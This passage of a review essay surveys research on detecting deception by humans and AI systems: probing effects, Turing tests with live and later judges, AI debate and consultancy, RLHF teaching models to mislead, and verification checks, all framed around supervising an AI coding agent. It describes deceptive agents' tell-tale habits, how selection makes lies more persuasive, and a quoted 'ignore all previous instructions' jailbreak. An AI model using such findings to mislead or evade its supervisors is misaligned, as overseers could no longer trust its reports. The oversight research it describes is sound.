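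Liars did behave differently under questioning. They made more eye contact, while truth-tellers showed no significant increase, and at first they gave shorter answers that drew more follow-up questions. Buller and colleagues concluded that the questions had signalled doubt and that liars had responded by managing their appearance. This became the standard explanation, in which a question makes the speaker think the listener is suspicious, so the speaker tries to appear more honest and convinces the listener.

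Levine and McCornack tested this in *Behavioral Adaptation, Confidence, and Heuristic-Based Explanations of the Probing Effect* by removing any chance for speakers to adapt. They filmed students explaining their answers to an attitude questionnaire, after an assistant had altered some of the answers so that the students had to defend opinions they didn't hold. The interviewer asked everyone the same neutral follow-up question. The researchers then edited the tapes into four versions. One kept the neutral question, two replaced it with either a friendly or an openly sceptical one, and the last cut the question and joined the two halves of the answer.

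The speakers' behaviour was therefore identical in every version, but the 337 viewers still found them more honest when they saw them questioned. Adaptation cannot explain that difference, and the data did not support the idea that questions simply make viewers more confident in their own judgment. Two further studies tested whether people use a rule of thumb, roughly that someone who has answered questions has passed a check. One gave ambiguous results and the other supported the idea.

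Levine and McCornack also doubted the earlier evidence for adaptation. Researchers had observed nine changes in behaviour after probing, but six of them, such as more hesitation, normally make a speaker look less honest. In one study that recorded 25 behaviours, six varied with how suspicious the speaker thought the listener was, but no correlation exceeded 0.19, so perceived suspicion accounted for less than 4% of the variation in each of the six.

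The two camps had argued about this before, and *Behavioral adaptation in deceptive transactions fact or fiction* (1996) is a reply to an earlier critique by Levine and McCornack. In October 2001, the journal *Human Communication Research* printed the experiment with the edited tapes immediately before the one on dialogue and monologue. The two experiments contradict each other less than they seem to. The edited tapes show that the probing effect can occur without adaptation, but they can't show whether liars adapt when they get the chance, because the researchers designed the tapes so that nobody could.

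The probing effect also has limits. *Post-probe decision making in a prison context* (Thompson, Bond and colleagues, 2004) found the opposite effect in a prison, perhaps because people there expect lies. The choice of questions also matters, as it did in the police interviews. *Deception detection and question effects* (Levine, 2023) found accuracy ranging from about 30% to 65%. Even so, when someone reviews a log in which a colleague has already questioned an AI agent, the agent's answers may look more trustworthy simply because the colleague asked for them.

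### Liars who type

Much of this research concerns eye contact, nodding and tone of voice, which an AI agent does not display in a text window. Woodworth, Hancock and Goorha (2005), in *The Motivational Enhancement Effect*, repeated the conversation task in live text chat. They paired 148 students with strangers and had each pair discuss the topics from the 2001 experiment, either face to face or from separate computers. The speaker again lied about two of the four topics. The experimenters falsely told half the speakers that research had shown that skill at lying predicts success in jobs and friendships.

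Receivers learned only after the conversation, when they reviewed a videotape or transcript of it, that their partner might have lied. They rated deceptive answers 6.86 out of 10 for truthfulness and truthful answers 7.72, whereas the speakers had rated their own answers 1.78 and 9.37. So receivers did distinguish deceptive answers from truthful ones, but only slightly. Overall, they were about as accurate in chat as face to face.

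Motivation made a difference only in chat, where receivers were less accurate with highly motivated speakers than with unmotivated ones. In chat, they rated motivated speakers' lies and truths as about equally truthful, but face to face they rated the lies as less truthful. Woodworth and colleagues suggest that typing frees liars from the nervous behaviour that gives them away in person, and that motivated liars use the extra time to plan and edit their messages. In a separate analysis of the language, motivated liars avoided explaining causes, which might have exposed them, and their partners asked fewer questions.

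This experiment scored accuracy as the gap between the same two ratings as the 2001 experiment, so it has the same weakness. Motivated speakers also admitted to being less truthful overall, which would widen the gap even if receivers judged just as well. But receivers' own ratings also support the finding, so it does not depend entirely on the score.

The advantage that text gives a motivated liar also may not depend on live conversation. Woodworth and colleagues cite a static 1983 experiment in which DePaulo and others had speakers lie to a panel of judges. Highly motivated liars succeeded more often than less motivated ones when the judges had only a typed transcript, and less often when the judges could see and hear them. Live chat may also let liars use each reply from the listener when composing the next message, but the 2005 experiment had no separate group of readers that could show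 how much this helps.

### What a reader sees of the adjustment

When a supervisor questions an agent by text, the complete log contains every word that passed between them. If the supervisor asks sharply whether the agent touched the tests, and the agent's next answer is longer and more careful than its last, the log shows both. A transcript of a face-to-face conversation leaves out the frown that warned the liar, so the reader can't see why he revised his story.

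A reader can't tell from a single conversation how the speaker would have answered a neutral question. In the 1989 interviews, honest speakers also talked longer, paused more and made more speech errors once the interviewer started asking why. The researchers could separate the liars' reactions from everyone else's only because they had asked honest speakers the same questions and had conducted other interviews without probing. A reader with one log can easily mistake an ordinary response to being questioned for a liar's adjustment. Some adjustments leave no trace. The speakers in the chat experiment had about five minutes to plan their stories, and their partners never saw the drafts they rewrote before pressing enter.

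The live supervisor doesn't see the drafts either, but she can hide her suspicion, ask the same question again in a friendlier way, or drop the subject and come back to it an hour later. The reader of a transcript can see only the results of what she tried.

This affects what researchers can learn by giving the record of a live game to matched readers. Both kinds of judge face the same answers, so the liar's adjustments can fool them both. If the live judges do worse, the likely causes are rapport and divided attention. To measure adaptation, researchers would have to make only some of the live judges suspicious, then give the records from both groups to similar readers. They would also have to prevent the wording of the questions from influencing the readers, as the edited tapes prevented it. If readers then caught fewer lies in the records from suspicious judges, the liars' adjustments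 would have worked.

Measuring how a suspicious question changes a person's answers takes many pairs of people, because no one can have the same conversation twice. An AI agent is easier to study because researchers can restart it from the same point in a log, ask a neutral question in some runs and a suspicious one in others, and compare the answers.

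## The Turing test with live judges and with later readers

The Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, produces many typed conversations that other people can read and judge later. In its two-party form, a human interrogator exchanges messages with a hidden witness, then decides whether the witness is a person or a machine. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell it from a person. Turing thought the questioning was essential, and compared it to an oral exam that shows whether a student understands a subject or has only memorised it.

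In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025) tested whether people are better at telling humans from AIs when they ask the questions themselves. They ran ordinary Turing tests and a "displaced" Turing test, in which other people read transcripts of the finished games and gave their own verdicts.

In the live part, 111 undergraduates played 616 games of up to five minutes, 395 with an AI witness and 221 with a human one. Most of the AI witnesses were OpenAI's GPT-4o with one of nine prompts. One prompt, TIKTOK, told it to write informally and make spelling and grammar mistakes. Another told it only that it was in a Turing test and should persuade the interrogator that it was human. The researchers also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges were paying attention.

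Fifty other people from the same population then read 50 randomly chosen transcripts each, so each transcript received about four verdicts. The researchers ran half the live games, then half the readings, then the rest of each, so that both groups took part over the same period. They also had GPT-4o judge the transcripts.

| Judge | Correct on AI witnesses | Correct on human witnesses | Overall | Overall if half the witnesses were AI |
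|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live interrogators | 60% | 71% | 64% | 65.5% |
| Readers | 53% | 73% | 60% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 92% | 49% | 58.5% |
| Call every witness an AI | 100% | 0% | 64% | 50% |

The 4-point gap between live interrogators and readers was not statistically significant (p = 0.387). It shrinks to 2.5 points in the last column, which uses Park and Levine's formula to adjust for an even mix of witnesses. It shrinks because live interrogators said "AI" slightly more often than readers did, which raises accuracy when 64% of the witnesses are AI. Unlike the conversation partners in the older studies of lying, these interrogators were, if anything, less trusting than the readers, perhaps because their whole task was to be suspicious.

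Readers' accuracy also varied widely among the AI witnesses. They recognised ELIZA as an AI 88% of the time, but TIKTOK only 16% of the time. They judged TIKTOK to be human in the other 84% of cases, more often than they did the real humans (73%). The 53% average for AI witnesses in the table therefore depends heavily on which witnesses the researchers included, and an adversary who could choose the prompt would choose TIKTOK.

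### Why an earlier study found a larger gap

In a similar 2024 comparison by the same researchers, readers did 16.2 points worse than live interrogators. But the readers and interrogators came from different populations, so the gap could have come from that difference or from reading instead of questioning. The 2025 study removed this confound by recruiting both from the same population.

Live interrogators scored almost the same in both studies (64.8% and 64%), so most of the change came from the readers. Readers also agreed with the original interrogator more often when both came from the same population (68% of cases, compared with 55%). Rathi and colleagues suggest that people with similar backgrounds have similar ideas about how humans and machines behave. Such readers might have asked similar questions, which would make the answers more useful to them.

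A gap of this size can arise between two groups who both judge live. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the same game with San Diego undergraduates and with paid online workers recruited through Prolific. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side and had to pick the person. Across all games, the students picked correctly about 61% of the time and the online workers about 47%. Both groups took part in the conversations they judged, so taking part can't explain any of the difference. Some of the 14 points may come from who was being questioned, because students were questioning fellow students and could ask about campus life.

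### What the null result leaves open

"Not significant" means that the data are compatible with no difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. Rathi and colleagues report a test statistic of z = 0.866, which is the estimated difference divided by its standard error. A rough confidence interval follows from this:

standard error ≈ 4 / 0.866 ≈ 4.6 points

95% interval ≈ 4 ± 1.96 × 4.6, or about −5 to +13 points

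This calculation is approximate because the published percentages are rounded and the model may not measure the gap in percentage points. Even so, live interrogators could plausibly be 5 points worse than readers or 13 points better. A 13-point advantage would matter a lot to anyone deciding whether supervisors should question an AI agent or just read its logs.

To show that the two kinds of judge are equal for practical purposes, researchers would have to decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter. If they chose 5 points, the whole interval would have to lie between −5 and +5. That would take roughly three times as much data, even if the two groups then scored the same. The result does agree with the eleven controlled comparisons of partners and onlookers that Bond and DePaulo pooled, so a large advantage for live judges is less likely than one would conclude from this study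 alone.

The 7-point gap on AI witnesses is more relevant to oversight, because those witnesses were deceiving the judge. Rathi and colleagues did not test this gap separately. It is based on fewer games than the overall gap, so its interval is probably at least as wide and could easily include both zero and an advantage of 15 points.

The displaced test also has a limit that more data would not remove. As with the taped police interviews, someone else had already asked the questions and drawn out whatever evidence the transcript contained. The test took away only the judge's own questioning and the timing of the replies, so its result gives no reason to think that supervisors could stop asking questions altogether.

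Live judges in these games may have asked weak questions, which would give them little advantage over later readers. Rathi and colleagues raise this possibility, and the strategies that Jones and Bergen recorded in their later games support it. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few did so. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies, probably because language models are trained on so many descriptions of them. Nobody assigned the strategies at random, so the odder methods may seem more effective only because skilful interrogators preferred them.

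Readers and interrogators also tended to make the same mistakes. With scores of 64% and 60%, they would have agreed about 53% of the time if their errors had been unrelated, but they agreed 68% of the time. A second person who reads the log is therefore not a fully independent check on the interrogator.

### Language models as readers

In 1996, Watt proposed an inverted Turing test, in which a machine is the judge. GPT-4o was a poor judge in the 2025 study. It called 81% of witnesses human, including the TIKTOK witness 95% of the time, and did worse on longer transcripts. Its overall score was 49%, close to chance, partly because most witnesses were AI. With an even mix of humans and AIs, it would have scored 58.5%, still below both groups of people.

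Newer models do much better. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to pick the human witness in each of 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right 77.9% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 75.9%, compared with 54.6% for the original interrogators. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on statistical patterns in the wording, reached 89.4%. So the conversations contained a good deal of evidence that the interrogators had missed.

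The language models lost much of their advantage over guessing when the witness was better disguised. Some AI witnesses had a "persona" prompt that told them to act like an introverted young person who uses slang. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.8% against witnesses without this prompt and 59.0% against witnesses with it, while the human interrogators' score fell from 68.5% to 39.9%. GPTZero still did well against witnesses with the persona prompt, but it was right only 59% of the time when the machine was ELIZA, which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 always identified. Hager and colleagues also point out that these judges are newer than the witnesses, so they may have been trained on the witnesses' writing.

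A judge can fail because the text contains no useful evidence or because the judge doesn't use the evidence that is there. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separated these explanations in a static study with more than 3,800 human judges. Each judge saw pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by a GPT model. A simple statistical classifier, using features such as length, typos and punctuation, identified the source of 98.3% of answers when the model was GPT-4 and 92.5% when it was GPT-5. The human judges did better than chance with both models, but much worse with GPT-5 than with GPT-4. Most of the evidence was still in the text, but people were using less of it. GPT-5 was better than people at telling the answers apart, whereas GPT-4 was worse.

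### Longer games and better judges

Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) argue in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that language models have appeared to pass because of short time limits, such as five minutes. In their three-player test with GPT-4, participants took more than five minutes, and only one mistook the model for a person.

Later experiments make time pressure a less convincing explanation. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real human 73% of the time with the persona prompt and 36% of the time without it. The researchers then ran 15-minute games with new online participants, who exchanged a median of 22 messages per conversation. They chose GPT-5 over the human in 59% of games. Llama 3.1 was the only language model tested in both versions, and online participants chose it in 65% of the five-minute games and 56% of the 15-minute games. The extra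 time may have helped a little, but chance could explain a change of that size, and interrogators still did no better than guessing.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, set no time limit. They expected a model to struggle in Finnish, because its training data contain less Finnish than English and because everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Thirty-six Finnish judges each questioned a person and ChatGPT 5.2 in games that lasted 30 to 100 minutes. At the end, 17 chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and three were undecided.

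Segersven and Henttonen counted this as a pass because accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. But with only 36 games, the result is also compatible with judges being right about two-thirds of the time. Judges questioned less thoroughly than the length of the games suggests, since the median judge asked five questions while answering someone else's.

The Finnish judges often relied on the wrong cues. They did worst when they judged by language, for example by treating slang as a sign of a human. They did somewhat better when they looked for a personal history and tastes, or tested for known weaknesses of language models. As in the San Diego games, what people looked for seems to have mattered more than how much time they had.

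These experiments provide little direct evidence on whether experts or highly motivated judges would do better. No system passed the Loebner Prize, an annual competition with expert judges that ran from 1990 to 2020, according to *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). But the entrants were much weaker than current models. Jones and Bergen suggest that future studies try expert interrogators, rewards for correct answers and practice with feedback.

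For now, there are only indirect measures of expertise. Participants' knowledge of language models and their use of chatbots did not consistently predict accuracy in Jones and Bergen's games or among the readers in the 2025 study. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better at identifying GPT-5's answer when asked which was the AI's, but not when asked which was the human's. Expertise in the topic may be more useful. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which the model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

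### Passing as human and lying about a fact

Jones told UC San Diego, in *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the Turing test "is a game about lying for the models". The lie is specifically about what they are. A coding agent's supervisor already knows that the agent is a machine and wants to know something else, such as whether it disabled a test.

The two tasks call for different evidence. In one of the 2025 games, the judge was completely confident that a real student was an AI because the student had talked about bringing chips and guacamole to a Friendsgiving dinner. In another, the judge was just as sure that the TIKTOK witness was human because it used abbreviations like "hbu". Tone and spelling are some evidence of whether a writer is human, but very little evidence of whether a test was disabled. A supervisor can also check a claim about a test against files and logs,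 whereas an interrogator in a five-minute chat usually can't check a stranger's account of dinner.

In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) built a game that comes closer to the supervisor's problem. Visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two AI agents about an incident such as a break-in to an email account. Both agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the players knew both were machines. One agent was told to answer truthfully, and the other was allowed to lie about the facts. Players could ask each agent up to four questions before deciding which one to shut off.

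Players chose the deceiver in 235 of 415 games (56.6%), slightly better than guessing. Those who accused an agent directly were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those who did not. Asking about specific facts in the case, such as timestamps, did not help either. The case was fictional, so players had no independent records that could contradict a lie, and both agents knew the shared facts.

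The transcripts again contained evidence that the players did not use. The deceptive agent hedged in 29.8% of its answers, compared with 16.6% for the truthful one, and it turned questions back on the player three times as often. A simple classifier based on features like these identified the deceiver in 75.6% of games. The classifier had an advantage over the players, because it learned from hundreds of games with the answers supplied, while players learned the truth only after giving their verdict. A deceiver that knew about these habits could also try to drop them, as in the toy example of vague answers.

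In one of the three scenarios, the deceiver impersonated a superhero, so it had to lie about its identity as well as the facts. Players did worst there, at 46.7%, compared with 59.9% and 55.4% in the other two. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14), so it is too early to say that false identities are harder to detect than false facts.

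## AI debate and consultancy with human judges

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In a debate, two experts argue for opposing answers before a less informed judge. The idea depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. In consultancy, a single expert argues for an answer that the researchers assigned, which may be right or wrong. In experiments on AI debate, the experts can quote from a source that the judge cannot read, whereas the players in *RogueAI* had no records to check the agents' answers against.

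### One story, two protocols

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, took their questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The questions were about science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words, which the experts could read and the judges could not. In one story, the narrator, Corrigan, meets a job-seeker called Ildwar Gorb who claims to be an alien. A judge might have to decide whether Corrigan distrusts Gorb, which is the correct answer, or sees him as a hero.

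In the debate, two copies of a language model argue for different answers. They write their opening arguments at the same time, then criticise each other over two more rounds. One might quote Corrigan's curt "Good-by, Mr. Gorb." The other might quote him saying that he "could appreciate his cleverness intellectually". A program marks any quotation that matches the story word for word as verified, so it would verify both. But the second quotation leaves out the start of the sentence, where Corrigan says he wasn't buying it. The opposing debater has the whole story and can supply the missing words.

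In consultancy, only the consultant has read the story. A consultant assigned to argue that a character is a hero can quote just the flattering half of a sentence, and the judge has to ask for the rest without knowing it exists. The consultant argues for the right answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant will score 50%.

Khan and colleagues ran each protocol in a static and an interactive version. In interactive debate, the judge could comment or ask questions after each round, and both debaters saw these. In static debate, the judge read a finished transcript without questions. In static consultancy, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo stood in for the judge and asked questions during the conversation, and a person then read the transcript. Comparing the two versions of debate therefore tests whether questions help, while comparing the two versions of consultancy tests whether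 a person's questions work better than a language model's.

### The 2024 results

The experts were also GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 model. Newer models have long surpassed it, so the numbers are now mostly of historical interest. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their decisions well. In the test phase, these judges made 953 judgements about 47 questions. In a separate experiment, people who saw only a question and its two possible answers were right 60% of the time.

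Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. Neither format showed a significant difference in accuracy between the static version and the interactive one, in which judges could ask questions. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both the static version (p = 0.001) and the interactive one (p = 0.048).

If the four conditions split the judgements about equally, each had roughly 238. The true difference between static and interactive debate could then be about 6 points in either direction. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because the same 21 people judged repeatedly, but the estimate is still more precise than the one from the Turing test comparison.

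Extra questions had not helped, but the scores left limited room for improvement. Earlier annotators who could read the stories averaged 89% on QuALITY's hard questions, although Khan and colleagues expected a higher figure for the clearer questions they selected. Some room remained, because combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised debate accuracy to 95–98%. Each judge had seen a separately generated debate on the question, so the gain may come partly from averaging out weak debates.

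### Why asking questions did not help

Khan and colleagues read every case in which a judge chose the wrong answer and labelled the causes. One mistake could have several.

| Cause of the mistake | Share of wrong consultancies | Share of wrong debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not draw key evidence out of the consultant | 74% | – |
| Judge went along with the consultant despite no plausible evidence | 14% | – |
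| Expert on the right side chose poor quotations | 13% | 67% |
| Debater on the right side did not respond to the opponent's arguments | – | 26% |
| Judge misread the text or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |
| Expert on the right side did not address the judge's question | 3% | 5% |

The largest figure in the table is for consultancy judges who failed to get the key quotation. A judge might ask whether anything in the story suggests that Corrigan distrusts Gorb, and the consultant might offer something harmless or say there is nothing. An honest consultant would say the same if the story contained no such passage. Hartwig's trained interviewers avoided this problem because they had a case file and could ask about facts that the suspect might deny. The judges here had no file, and their questions were weak partly because they didn't know what to ask about.

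A debater has the file, so it can find and quote the passage that would hurt its opponent without waiting for the judge to ask. When the debater misses that passage, as in many of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge is poorly placed to request it. This is probably the main reason questions added nothing to debate. The labels are only indirect evidence, however, because the researchers assigned them afterwards, knowing the right answers.

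Word limits are a less convincing explanation. The judge had only two chances to ask questions, and each debater had at most 150 words per round, so answering the judge left fewer words for rebuttal. But in an earlier trial of static debate, Khan and colleagues compared arguments of around 100 words with arguments of more than 300, and accuracy in all their static debate experiments with human judges and GPT-4 debaters stayed between 86% and 92%. Nobody tested whether longer answers to the judge's questions would help.

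More rounds did not improve accuracy in debate, at least when the judges were language models. In consultancy, where GPT-4-Turbo asked questions between rounds, accuracy rose as the rounds continued. The judges also became less willing to believe any consultant, right or wrong. The rise in accuracy fits the idea that questions help more when there is no opponent to raise them, but longer consultancies also gave the judge more material from the story.

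Khan and colleagues also varied what the experts could show to language-model judges. The judges were least accurate when experts could argue but not quote, and most accurate when experts could only quote. Arguing in their own words helped the experts who defended the wrong answer. The coding agent's supervisor might likewise learn more from the raw test output than from the agent's explanation of it.

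### Selecting arguments that persuade

For each argument in these transcripts, the expert (a debater or consultant) wrote 16 drafts. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which had not read the story either, acted as a judge and estimated how likely it would be to side with each draft against an opponent who offered no evidence. The expert used the draft with the highest estimate, a method called best-of-N selection (here, N = 16). In the Gorb example, one draft scored 99.98% and another 95.3%.

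Selection can make a mediocre liar much more dangerous. If a single draft has probability q of fooling the judge, the chance that at least one of N independent drafts would do so is

1 − (1 − q)^N

With q = 0.1 and N = 16, this comes to 81%. The calculation assumes the rating model can recognise the draft that would work, which favours the liar.

Selecting for a judge's approval also helps experts on the right side, so its effect on accuracy depends on which side becomes more persuasive relative to the other. With language-model judges, consultants defending wrong answers gained more, and accuracy in consultancy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending correct answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones. In debate, the debater on the right side gained more, so accuracy rose as the debaters became more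 persuasive.

Khan and colleagues made a rough check of the debate result with human judges. When they replaced GPT-4-Turbo with two less persuasive models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, the judges did worse in debate. The judges got almost the same results with both models, although language-model judges had rated one well above the other. Different things apparently persuade people and language models, so drafts chosen for persuading GPT-4-Turbo are unlikely to be the worst that a human judge could face.

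Best-of-N doesn't change the model itself, but many AI systems are also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated ones more common. If the raters can't tell which outputs are correct, the model can get high ratings for wrong answers that sound right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared a model before and after this training, on QuALITY questions and on programming problems. The researchers could automatically check whether each output was correct, and they recruited people with relevant expertise to judge the outputs.

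Their most important measure is the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accept as correct. They calculated it only on problems that both versions of the model got wrong. Otherwise, a trained model that had fixed only its obvious mistakes would be left with subtle ones, and its false positive rate would rise even if it had become no better at misleading people. If training teaches a model to mislead, the false positive rate should rise, and human approval should rise by more than correctness does. They concluded that RLHF had this effect on both kinds of problem.

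The judges in that study rated fixed outputs, so a static study can detect adaptation that happened during training. But it misses any adjustment that a system makes to a particular judge.

### Human experts and controversial claims

People can be better liars than the language models of 2023. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of stories but recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, as experts and judges. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 human debates and 74% of the 96 human consultancies (p = 0.04). In both protocols, the judges took turns with the experts and decided when to stop, so the study has no static version for comparison.

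The scores give a bleaker view of consultancy than the accuracies do. Judges stated a probability for each answer, and their score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability they gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who said 50% and stopped at once would score −1. The average was −0.89 in human debate and −1.24 in human consultancy. Without the charge for extra rounds, the consultancy average would still be slightly below −1. The formula punishes confident mistakes heavily: a judge who is 95% sure of the wrong answer scores −4.3 before the charge. Consultancy judges were right three times out of four, but on this measure they would have done no worse by stating 50% and never talking to the consultant.

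Dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time. The judges' most common mistake was again failing to get the key evidence, which happened in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, though there were only about 25 of these.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. In consultancies, they were right more often when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer (87%) than a correct one (74%), apparently because it lied badly. Khan and colleagues found the opposite, with most of the judges' errors occurring when the consultant defended a wrong answer.

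Best-of-16 selection may explain part of the conflict, since it makes wrong consultants more persuasive. It can't explain all of it, because debate still came out ahead when Khan and colleagues tested unselected GPT-4 arguments. Chance may account for much of the rest. Michael and colleagues had only 87 AI debates and 76 AI consultancies, so their result is compatible with anything from a 15-point disadvantage for debate to a 10-point advantage. The two teams also used different prompts and judges. In a 2022 study that Quanta Magazine describes, people did no better on hard multiple-choice questions when they heard AI-written arguments for different answers.

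*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, a topic on which judges already have opinions, whereas they rarely have any about an obscure science-fiction story. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half held sceptical ones. They gave an initial verdict, went through a debate or a consultancy with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then gave a final verdict. They could ask questions in both protocols, and each protocol had 448 sessions.

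Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after. This average hides how much the consultant moved people, which becomes clear when the sessions are divided by whether the consultant was right:

| Consultant's position | Sessions | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong | 230 | 61% | 37% |

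Correct consultants helped judges about as much as incorrect ones harmed them. Judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in 73% of sessions, and being able to question it did not protect them much from incorrect consultants.

Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points among judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points among sceptics, though the smaller difference could be due to chance (p = 0.2). Some people judged many claims, so the sessions were not independent and the exact effect sizes are somewhat uncertain.

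| Experiment | Experts | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 drafts | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70.1% | 60.0% |

Three of the four comparisons favour debate by about 10 points. None of them compares debate with letting the judge inspect the source directly, as the coding agent's supervisor often can.

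### Critics and checks

When the judge can see the work, a debate helps only if the other expert notices something the judge would have missed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on programming problems and logic puzzles, with language models in every role. A proposer wrote a solution and argued for it, and a critic said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition had no critic.

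The judge's score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that accepts everything scores poorly. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. The gain came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions. The judge also did much less of its own checking once it could read a critic's opinion, and tended to report the disagreement instead of investigating it. A human supervisor could do the same with a second AI reviewer. But five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues present theirs as a hypothesis.

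Back-and-forth added little here too. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single independent critique. Letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect in preliminary runs, matching Khan and colleagues' result.

Questions might work better if their answers had to pass a test. In what computer scientists call an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover and can catch false claims however cleverly the prover responds. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts this to a person questioning a language model. The person accepts a claim only after enough checks have passed, and each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim whatever the model says. Answers that only clarify can guide later checks, but they don't count as evidence.

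One of Zhang and colleagues' examples is a conference schedule that the model claims has no conflicts. The organiser picks a requirement at random and compares it with fixed records. If a quarter of the requirements are violated, a false claim has a 75% chance of passing one check and about a 10% chance (0.75⁸) of passing eight. The organiser can also wrongly reject an honest model's schedule. If the organiser makes a mistake on 2% of checks and rejects the schedule whenever a check seems to fail, a valid schedule passes all eight only 85% of the time. Zhang and colleagues work out how many checks keep both kinds of error acceptably low.

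By this standard, a verified quotation in consultancy is a poor check. The consultant chose the flattering half-sentence about Gorb, and it matches the story whether or not Corrigan distrusts him. The organiser's check is better because she chooses at random and the model doesn't control the records. The supervisor could similarly rerun a random sample of the tests the agent reported as passed.

The guarantee depends on knowing how often a check lets a false claim through and how often people carry out the check wrongly. Zhang and colleagues take those rates as given. In their simulations, which used only language models, answers the verifier accepted without asking for a revision were more accurate for some pairs of models but not others. Nobody has yet shown that human judges would do better under these rules than in ordinary consultancy.

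### What assigned positions leave out

In the experiments with human judges, the researchers decided who would argue for the wrong answer. This makes accuracy easy to measure, but it removes several choices that a real deceiver would have.

A consultant that is wrong half the time is much less reliable than any system people would choose to use. If Rahman and colleagues' consultant had been right 95% of the time and the judges had behaved as before, the judges would have been right in about 82% of cases (0.95 × 84 + 0.05 × 37), compared with 95% if they had always believed it. Judges would probably trust such a consultant more, and would then catch fewer of its rare false claims. The 10-point advantage of debate therefore can't be carried over to a system that is usually right.

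Elasky and colleagues object that forcing a model to defend an answer it would not endorse makes consultancy look artificially weak. In their own study, proposers defended answers they had produced, and critics were free to agree. Michael and colleagues chose the forced version as a worst case of what might happen when training rewards answers that only sound true. Both designs are reasonable, but the forced one tests what happens when a system is already misleading people and doesn't measure how often that will occur.

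Judges' accuracy against models told to lie may also be too optimistic a guide to their accuracy against a model with its own reasons to deceive, which might lie more skilfully. Khan and colleagues had trouble with models that conceded when told to defend a wrong answer, and they picked the most plausible wrong answers partly to prevent this. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* reports that models were more persuasive when assigned the side they already believed, although judges comparing arguments in pairs rated those against the model's beliefs as better written or argued.

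In these debates, one of the two answers was always right, and one expert defended it. Outside the laboratory, both experts may be wrong, or they may agree on the same false answer. A deceptive system could also report honestly on everything the supervisor can look up and lie only where the evidence is hard to quote. Khan and colleagues' judges never faced that strategy, because the researchers chose the questions and every answer depended on a text that the opponent could read.

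## Mafia, Werewolf and Among Us

A hidden-role game has more suspects than a debate. A minority of players with secret roles deceives the majority, who have to work out which players are lying. Every honest player is a live judge who can question anyone, but some of the players offering advice are deceivers. The group votes on whom to remove, so a liar who persuades a few people can get an innocent player thrown out. These games suit research on deception because the rules give certain players a reason to deceive, and researchers know which players they are.

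### One round of Mafia

Mafia is a party game from 1986, and Werewolf is the same game with werewolves in place of the mafia. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) used a version with ten players. Two are mafia and know each other's roles, while the other eight, the bystanders, know only their own.

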